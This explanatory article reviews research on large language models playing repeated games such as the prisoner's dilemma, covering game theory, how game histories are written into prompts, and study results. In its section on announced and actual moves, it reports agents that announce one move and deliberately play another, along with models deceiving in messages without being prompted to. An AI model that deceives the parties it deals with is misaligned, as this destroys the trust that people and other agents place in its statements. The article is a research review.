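# Large language models in repeated economic games: how the record of past rounds shapes their choices

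## Repeated games, and how a language model plays one

Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In recent years researchers have had them play the small games that economists use to study cooperation and conflict, often for many rounds against the same opponent. A model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the experimenter includes in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Experimenters describe those rounds in very different ways. The results are hard to interpret without some game theory and an understanding of what happens in a single round.

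### The stage game

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
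|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns more by defecting whatever the column player does: 5 instead of 3 if the column player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so defection is a dominant strategy for both, meaning that it does better than every alternative against anything the others may do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who defects alone gets 5 instead of 3. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since each would get 3 instead of 1. Games like this, in which each player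 gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

Many games have no dominant strategy. Suppose two players each pick A or B, and each earns 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. Both picking A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both picking B. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. The right pick depends on what the other player will pick, and past rounds are often the best evidence of that.

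When the same players play one game for many rounds and know the past play, the single game is called the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. The history is the record of all past actions and payoffs. A strategy for the repeated game must specify a choice for every possible history. The prisoner's dilemma has 64 possible histories after three rounds and more than a million after ten.

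### Why repetition changes the incentives

The prisoner's dilemma was a repeated game from the start. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it one hundred times, as Steven Kuhn recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The two did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, distinguished games of fixed length from games in which another round is always possible, and the theory still depends on that distinction.

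Suppose two players know that their repeated prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in round 10 can affect a later round, so both defect, as they would in a one-off game. They will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so cooperating in round 9 can earn no reward, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it leaves constant defection as the only pair of strategies that is still an equilibrium after every possible history.

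The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, even after the other has cooperated nine times running. People do not play as the argument predicts. Kuhn reports that they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. If a player thinks there is even a slight chance that the other simply copies its opponent's previous move, equilibria can exist in which both cooperate until close to the end.

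If any round may be followed by another, players have no known last round from which to start backward induction. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. A payoff one round ahead then counts for δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds ahead for δ² times, and so on. The same arithmetic describes an endless game whose players care less about later payoffs, which is why δ is called the discount factor.

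Now let both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for the rest of the game. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work out when this holds together for exactly the payoffs above. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

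Cooperation pays at least as well when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, so an even chance of another round is enough. If the lone defector's payoff is 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 7/9. The threat behind the strategy is credible because once both players defect in every round, neither gains by being the only one to return to cooperation.

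Some experiments with language models use continuation probabilities far above that threshold. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told their models that each round had a high chance, for instance 99 percent, of leading to another. At 99 percent, with the payoffs above, steady cooperation would earn an expected 300 points, while defecting against grim trigger would earn 104.

Cooperation is only one possible outcome, however. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* gives a version of the folk theorem in which sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game would. Sadler's *Repeated Games* states a broader version, which covers any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff opponents can hold that player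 to, here 1 point a round. Two patient players could always cooperate, or they could take turns exploiting each other and average about 2.5 points each a round. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

When the end of the game is uncertain, a model that cooperates in every round and a model that never cooperates may both be playing an equilibrium. The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which players chose the cooperative action, is therefore not enough to judge which of them plays well.

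### Four strategies

A few simple strategies recur in this research, as opponents for the models or as benchmarks for their play. Kuhn's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three of them: grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made Robert Axelrod's work on the game famous in the early 1980s. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0), so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

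Under best reply to observed frequencies, also called fictitious play, a player calculates the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action, treats those shares as the probabilities for the next round, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Whether two such players reach an equilibrium depends on the game.

The table shows each strategy's moves in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates once, defects twice and then cooperates again (C for cooperate, D for defect).

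| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |
| Best reply to frequencies | D | D | D | D | D |

Win-stay lose-shift looks the most forgiving here, because earning only 1 point from mutual defection in round 3 makes it switch back to cooperation. If the opponent had defected only once, win-stay lose-shift would have kept defecting, since it counts 5 points as a success. Tit-for-tat forgives more readily than grim trigger but needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation. For two tit-for-tat players at these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/3, because otherwise a player could gain by alternating between defection and cooperation and collecting 5, 0, 5, 0. Best reply to frequencies defects regardless of the record, because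 defection is dominant. The frequencies matter in games like the matching game, where a player who has seen A, B, A expects A with probability 2/3 and picks A.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the extra amount a player would have earned with a better choice, the opponents' actions staying as they were. Write aₜ for the player's action in round t, bₜ for the opponent's, and u(a, b) for the player's payoff. Per-round regret is

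rₜ = maxₐ u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ),

and cumulative regret over T rounds is

R = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

The per-round formula compares each choice with the best action for that round, which may differ from round to round, while cumulative regret compares the choices with the best single action played in every round.

The sum of per-round regret can differ from cumulative regret, as three rounds of the matching game show. If the opponent picks A, B, A and the player picks B, A, A, the player matches only in the last round and earns 1 point. Per-round regret is 1, then 1, then 0, for a total of 2. Always picking A would have earned 2 points and always picking B would have earned 1, so cumulative regret is 2 − 1 = 1. A player who matched all three times would have zero regret in every round and a cumulative regret of −1, because 3 points is more than any fixed action would have earned.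 In the prisoner's dilemma the sum of per-round regret always equals cumulative regret, because defection is the best action in every round and therefore also the best fixed action.

Neither measure accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to different moves. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for three rounds earns 9 points. Constant defection against those three cooperative moves would have earned 15, so cumulative regret is 6. But if the player had defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have retaliated from round 2 onwards, and the player would have earned 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. In social dilemmas, a player can therefore have both high regret and a high score.

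### One round with a language model

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play ten-round games drawn from a set of 144 two-player, two-action games. An ordinary computer program ran each game in a simple loop, prompting the models for their choices.

After two copies of a model have played two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, the program begins round 3 by joining three pieces of text into a prompt: the rules with their payoffs, the history, and a question asking for a choice. Akata and colleagues labelled the actions F and J so that loaded words such as "defect" would not influence the models. If F stands for defection, a line of the history might read "Round 2: you chose J and scored 3; the other player chose J and scored 3." The program writes a second prompt from the other player's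 side, and neither prompt contains the opposing player's choice for round 3.

The program reads an action from each copy's answer. If one action is F and the other is J, the program looks up the payoffs, 5 and 0, adds a line for round 3 to the record, and builds the prompts for round 4 with the longer history. Liu and colleagues used the same loop but varied the history length, the number of past rounds the models saw, from 0 to the latest 80. The history representation is the text that stands for the history in the prompt, which can be a full transcript, a table, statistics or a summary.

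The model retains nothing between these calls. Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that its standard interface is stateless and that they must send the full conversation every time. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies now also offer to store conversations for developers, but the service around the model stores them, not the model itself. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input in a chain of responses, even when the developer sends only the latest message.

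The model's internal parameters do not change during a game, so any learning over the rounds comes from the same fixed model reading a different text, which Akata and colleagues call in-context learning. A round that the program leaves out of the record cannot affect the model's next move, and an invented round affects it just as a real one would. Anthropic notes that earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude, and Liu and colleagues, in one of their tests, filled most of the record with cooperative rounds that nobody had played. The model also has no access to its reasons for an earlier move unless the program saves them and sends them back.

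A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one request, including its own output. It is measured in word fragments called tokens. The version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's example has a context window of 128,000 tokens. A record of 500 rounds at 30 tokens a round would use 15,000 tokens, while 500 replies at Liu and colleagues' limit of 2,000 tokens each would total a million.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0 the model picks the most likely token nearly every time, so repeated runs tend to produce similar output. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.7. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it gives its action. Liu and colleagues asked for it in their main experiments, while Akata and colleagues allowed only a single token as an answer.

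In self-play, as in the games of Liu and colleagues, all the players are copies of the same model. A fixed opponent follows a hand-coded strategy, such as tit-for-tat or, in one of Akata and colleagues' tests, defecting in the first round and cooperating in every later one. Because experimenters know a fixed opponent's rule, they can work out the best response to it. In self-play, each copy reacts to the other, so a single early defection can change everything both read afterwards.

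## How language models behave in standard repeated games

Most experiments on repeated games report past rounds in a single format, so differences within such an experiment come from the models, the opponents or the rules of the game. Comparing experiments is harder because each research team chose its own format.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

Akata and colleagues first posted their study in 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published an expanded version in 2025. The published version covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five are now several generations old, so their scores describe the models of 2023, but the study's design is still in use. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) cites it as a precedent for having GPT-5.2 and three other recent models play ten rounds against fixed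 opponents.

In their broad test, Akata and colleagues had every model play every other model, and itself, in each game, with all earlier rounds in the prompt. They scored a player by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had made the choices best for it. GPT-4 averaged 0.854, and Llama 2, the weakest, averaged 0.697. All five models did best in games where one outcome is best for both players. GPT-4 scored 0.992 in those games, but 0.798 in games where both players gain by matching but each prefers a different match. A player's score also depends on its opponent, since nobody can come near the maximum against someone who always defects.

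Akata and colleagues then looked closely at two games. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 8 points and mutual defection pays 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The models were told that the game would last ten rounds. One fixed opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected nine times, earning 90 points to its opponent's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the opponent 82. Defecting earned GPT-4 18 more points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54.

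Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, and two copies of GPT-4 did the same with each other. Against a constant defector, it cooperated once and then defected. These moves match the grim trigger strategy. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 both unforgiving and selfish, but the scores support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". A selfish player who knew the length of the game would have defected at least in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue, whereas people tend to cooperate more when further rounds are likely.

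The defection rates are all multiples of ten percent, which fits a single ten-round game for each pairing at temperature 0. But the researchers repeated the test against the one-time defector with other option labels, option orders, currencies and cover stories. Across the labels and currencies, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 percent in all but two variants, both of which paid in coins.

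When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. This earns 95 points, the maximum against this opponent, which never retaliates. Changing the labels and currencies had not stopped GPT-4 from defecting, but after they added a sentence saying that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, from round 3 in the 2023 version of the paper.

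### Taking turns

The second game is traditionally called "battle of the sexes". Two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns.

Akata and colleagues programmed an opponent to alternate between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so it matched the opponent in five of them. It scored 50 points and the opponent scored 35, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 85. GPT-4's rigid play lowered its score here, although it had raised it in the prisoner's dilemma.

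The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 could detect the pattern. It correctly predicted the opponent's next move from round 5 onwards when it was playing, and a player's moves from round 3 when it was asked as an outside observer of the same game. GPT-4 could therefore extract the pattern from the record of past rounds, but its choices did not reflect it.

This led to a prompting method that Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought. It first asks the model to predict the other player's move, then to choose its own in light of that prediction. With this method GPT-4 alternated from round 5, and its rate of matching the alternating opponent rose from 50 to 80 percent. The plain version limited GPT-4's answer to one token, so the extra step also gave it its first chance to write anything before choosing.

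Finally, 195 people recruited online played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, some against the plain version and others against the version prompted with social chain-of-thought. The researchers told them that the opponent might be a person or a machine. In the battle of the sexes, people scored higher against the prompted version (estimated effect 0.74, 95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores hardly differed (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51), though joint cooperation rose slightly. People were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

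### A kinder picture

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, reached a more favorable conclusion about Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5. They ran 100 games of the prisoner's dilemma in each setting, with 100 rounds per game. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The prompt told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run and showed it the latest ten rounds.

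The researchers tested whether the models understood the prompt. In every round of three 100-round games, they asked about the rules (the lowest payoff a player can get in one round), the sequence of play (what a player did in round 5) and the state of the game (a player's total so far). The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time. With an earlier prompt that left the models to add up the points themselves, Llama 2 did much worse on the questions about totals. Stating the totals in the prompt almost eliminated the errors. Without such a check, researchers can mistake a model's arithmetic errors for a strategy.

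The three models behaved quite differently:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated up to 40 percent of the time. Its cooperation then rose steeply, with the turning point between 60 and 70 percent.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even with hostile opponents, and did not reach full cooperation even with an opponent who always cooperated.
- Llama 3 stayed below 30 percent against every opponent who ever defected, and cooperated almost fully with one who never did.

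Fontana and colleagues matched each model's choices to known strategies. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger however often its opponent cooperated, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 moved from grim trigger to unconditional cooperation once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time. They judged Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than the human players in published experiments.

Fontana and colleagues report kinder behavior than Akata and colleagues partly because they did not test GPT-4. Llama 3, which they did test, behaves much like the GPT-4 that Akata and colleagues describe. The opponents also matter, because they played at random and did not react to the model's moves. Defecting in every round would therefore have earned the most, whatever the opponent's probability of cooperating. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lost points by forgiving, and Llama 3, the least friendly of the three,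 came closest to the best reply. A model cannot know at the start that its opponent is random, but a hundred rounds of unconnected moves are good evidence of it.

Some more recent work also finds models at least as cooperative as people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five open models played 100 rounds with a fixed partner. Qwen cooperated every time and earned 300 points, Falcon earned 293, Gemma 289, Llama 240 and Phi 177. The comparison group of 92 people, from an earlier experiment, averaged 212.2. In a second setting, where partners changed during the game, people averaged only 157 and every model earned at least 233. The models' totals are for individual agents, so chance may explain the smaller gaps between models.

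### One-shot dilemmas and ways to repair them

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns a bonus. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly always, most often in 100 percent of cases. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game.

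The researchers then added rules that make cooperation possible in equilibrium, even among selfish players. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, they simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. They did not run that simulation for the two reputation rules.

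| Rule | How it works | Average payoff, six models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no record | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Same partner, 80 percent chance of another round, last three rounds shown | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | New partner each round, with that partner's recent moves | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, long record | As above, plus the moves of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | |
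| Mediation | Players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan they know | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediators and contracts came from the models themselves, which drafted proposals and voted on them.

Repetition greatly increased cooperation, but the models still fell well short of full cooperation. With an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts five rounds on average. At the payoffs of this prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1 and 0), grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of continuing is at least 50 percent. Full cooperation was therefore possible in theory, and the models fell short for other reasons. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and traveler's dilemma, before any other player had defected.

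Reputation was less effective at sustaining cooperation, and giving models more information reduced cooperation further. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. When the partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. A reputation system has little effect when, as here, a good record doesn't make others more likely to cooperate.

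The results in the selection column are encouraging, but they come from a change in the mix of models, not from any model learning during the simulation. Models that did badly in the recorded match-ups became rare, and the remaining ones cooperated well with each other. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up only three times and rely on totals across many match-ups, so single cells of their data are weak evidence. They also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models wrote down. Under the added rules, the most common reasons for cooperating included the model's own payoff, so the same selfish instruction could support cooperation or defection depending on the rules.

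### Reasoning models in public goods games

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and everyone gets an equal share of it, whatever they put in. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing and still taking a share, which economists call free-riding.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In their version, four players each hold 100 points, contributions double, and a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials, first without and then with reasoning.

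| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and then with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all eight comparisons, but the amount varied widely, and Claude's cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without reasoning, so a lack of reasoning does not by itself make a model cooperative. The comparisons are also between separate products, which may differ in other ways. Li and Shirado addressed this by making GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent at fifteen steps.

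Groups of four models, in different mixtures of GPT-4o and o1, played ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture. Each new prompt reported the result of the previous round. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while cooperation in groups of only o1 stayed near 20 percent. In mixed groups, o1's cooperation rose somewhat, but GPT-4o's fell by more. Cooperation in groups with two of each fell from 57.5 percent to below 50. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

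The paper reports average earnings of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. These totals do not match the published prompt, which sets 100 points a round. At that rate, even a group that never contributed would average 1,000 points over ten rounds. The finding that the GPT-4o groups earned more is therefore safer to use than the size of the difference.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to that group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. One group let its members enforce cooperation by giving them 20 more tokens that they could spend on rewarding others (1 token adds 1) or punishing them (1 token removes 3). If all seven agents joined that group, each would get 52 tokens a round if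 everyone contributed fully and 40 if no one contributed. Agents saw their own last five rounds, including the reasons they had written down, and anonymous data about everyone else.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 tokens people gave in the experiment that inspired the design. The other non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. No agent in these four models' games gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the study counted as free-riding. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.39 tokens, and 69 percent of its contributions counted as free-riding. Contributions in its groups fell towards zero over the 15 rounds.

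Other reasoning models did not collapse in this way. OpenAI's o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort kept giving roughly 10 tokens whatever happened. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.28 tokens at low to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

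To enforce cooperation, human players handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model handed out fewer than 0.9. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B almost always rewarded, and GPT-4o-mini handed out one punishment for every two rewards.

In early 2025, turning on reasoning usually made OpenAI and Google models less cooperative, though the effect was small for Claude. By the time of *CoopEval*, models without reasoning were defecting in single rounds too. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. A simpler possible explanation is that they told the models to maximise points, whereas Li and Shirado stated no goal and described everything about the partner and the future as uncertain.

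### Announced moves and actual moves

Players in most of these games choose without communicating. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds communication before each choice. Groups of five agents, running GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, played six different games for ten rounds, with 20 independent runs of each condition. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, read all the announcements and then chose its actual move. Announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs. After the round, each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment. The next planning prompt contained these scores and comments instead of a record of play.

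How often a model acted against its announcement depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so in 96.7 percent of cases in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It did so in 15.3 percent of cases in a game whose payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaks already appeared in the model's private plan.

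Broken announcements did not always hurt anyone, so their rate is a poor guide to cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

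The models changed in different directions over the ten rounds. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke its announcements in every case in the first round, in 6 percent of cases in the second, and in 12 to 28 percent after that, while GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 90 to 100 percent of cases throughout. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must give up some of its payoff or everyone loses, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent.

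Llama did worse in mixed groups. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while the others earned 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, but the others did not do what they had announced. Llama's losses were larger when it spoke last, after reading every other announcement. The gap in earnings lasted all ten rounds, so the trust scores did not protect Llama.

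In groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, both models ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned the same payoff, 2.00. Nearly 90 percent of their announcements were false in the first round, and none were by the fourth. Their average trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 although their orders had not changed, so the higher scores reflected more accurate announcements.

The planning prompt in *When Agents Lie* asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation where no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents still deceived in 28.65 percent of messages when they shared goals and in 21.65 percent when they competed. The protocol of *When Agents Lie* is therefore not the only source of deceptive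 messages, though it may well inflate the share that agents plan in advance.

### What holds across the studies

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, including how much of the past the models saw.

| Study | Rounds | Independent runs | Past rounds in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | 10 | Apparently one per pairing | Every round |
| Fontana and colleagues | 100 | 100 | Last ten rounds, with total scores |
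| Li and Shirado | 10 | 100 | Report on the previous round |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 15 | 5, or 1 for two models | Last five rounds, with the agent's own reasons |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 5 on average | 3 | Last three rounds |
| Shi and colleagues | 10 | 20 | Trust scores and comments by the model |

Despite these differences, most models respond to defection by defecting, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models in *CoopEval*. Models differ in whether they return to cooperation afterwards, and GPT-4 did so only after a hint that the other player might have made a mistake.

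Repetition raises cooperation only under some conditions. It did so in *CoopEval*, where the models knew that another round was likely. Li and Shirado never told the models how long they would play, and their o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time over ten rounds, the same rate as in a single round.

The level of cooperation is the least stable result. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 single-round public goods games when its prompt named no goal, and in about 20 percent when *CoopEval* told it to maximise its points and let it reason first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation also differs between providers and between model generations, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports differences among Chinese laboratories. The newest model in the experiments described here is GPT-5.4, and even the stable pattern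 may not extend to the stronger models released since.

The same model can behave very differently in different set-ups. Two of the teams tested the same chat version of Llama 2 70B. In Akata and colleagues' ten-round games, it never defected, even against an opponent that defected every round, and it finished that game with 0 points. In Fontana and colleagues' games, it switched to steady defection against the same kind of opponent within about five to ten rounds. The two teams used different temperatures, answer formats, instructions and histories, so their results cannot show which of these caused the difference.

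## The ways past rounds can be written into a prompt

Before each round of a repeated game, a program turns the record of play into text for the model to read. Mathematically, this step is a function that takes the history and returns the history representation. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, a study of how language models learn which of several options gives the highest reward, call it a textualization function, φ. Two experiments with the same model, game and opponent can use different functions, so the models read different texts about the same past rounds.

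Most research teams have chosen φ ad hoc. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, set out a framework of three choices: whose actions the record includes, whether it reports payoffs or regrets, and whether the model receives the whole conversation or a summary. They kept every past round in the prompt and left the effect of dropping old rounds to future work. The table lists their three choices, followed by three more on which experiments differ.

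| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Whose actions | The model's own, or everyone's |
| Feedback | Payoffs, regrets, or neither |
| Form | Transcript, table, narrative, or statistics |
| Number of rounds | All of them, or only the latest few |
| The model's earlier replies | Kept, or removed |
| Author of a summary | A program, or a model |

### One history, five texts

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far. Six rounds are over. With the model's own move first, they went CC, CC, CD, DD, DC, CC. As a table, the history looks like this:

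| Round | You | Opponent | Your payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

Each player cooperated four times and earned 15 points. The model's own moves match tit-for-tat throughout. Four other texts could describe the same rounds:

- A narrative has a sentence or two for each round, such as "In round 3 you cooperated, the opponent defected, and you scored 0 to the opponent's 5."
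- Outcome counts reduce the game to "CC 3, CD 1, DC 1, DD 1."
- A two-round window contains only "Round 5: DC. Round 6: CC."
- A full transcript contains every message since the start: the program's report on each round and the model's complete reply, including any reasoning before the choice.

### Whose actions, and payoffs or regrets

Goodyear and colleagues see reasons both for and against including the other players' actions in the prompt. A model can use them to predict what the others will do next, but they also give it more text to process. Many learning algorithms don't need the others' actions, only the payoffs that resulted from them.

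In the six-round example, the opponent's moves are redundant if the record includes the payoffs. Each payoff (3, 0, 5 or 1) comes from only one combination of moves, so a model can infer from "you cooperated and scored 0" that the opponent defected. Likewise, a model that has the rules and both players' moves can look up every payoff, and several experiments rely on this. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) and the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues all list both players' moves without payoffs. If the program leaves out both the opponent's moves and the payoffs, the record contains no information about the opponent.

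Goodyear and colleagues' program calculates the regret for each round, so the model doesn't have to. In the example, the regrets are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2. Defection was the better move in every round, so regret is 0 after every defection, whatever the opponent did.

A model that sees only its own moves and regrets cannot tell in round 5 whether its opponent cooperated in round 4, so it cannot follow tit-for-tat. In a social dilemma, the record also favors defection, because it shows a positive regret for every cooperative move and zero regret for every defection. Regrets help when researchers want a model to find the equilibrium. In the routing game of Goodyear and colleagues, they brought play closer to equilibrium when one route was dominant.

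### Layout and added statistics

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* compares four layouts of the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma: a table or a narrative, each with or without statistics. The table has the five columns shown above. The statistics include each player's cooperation rate, total and average payoffs, and the number of times each joint outcome occurred. A reader could calculate all of these from the rounds, so the four versions contain the same information. Even so, when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation differed by up to 6.2 percentage points between versions.

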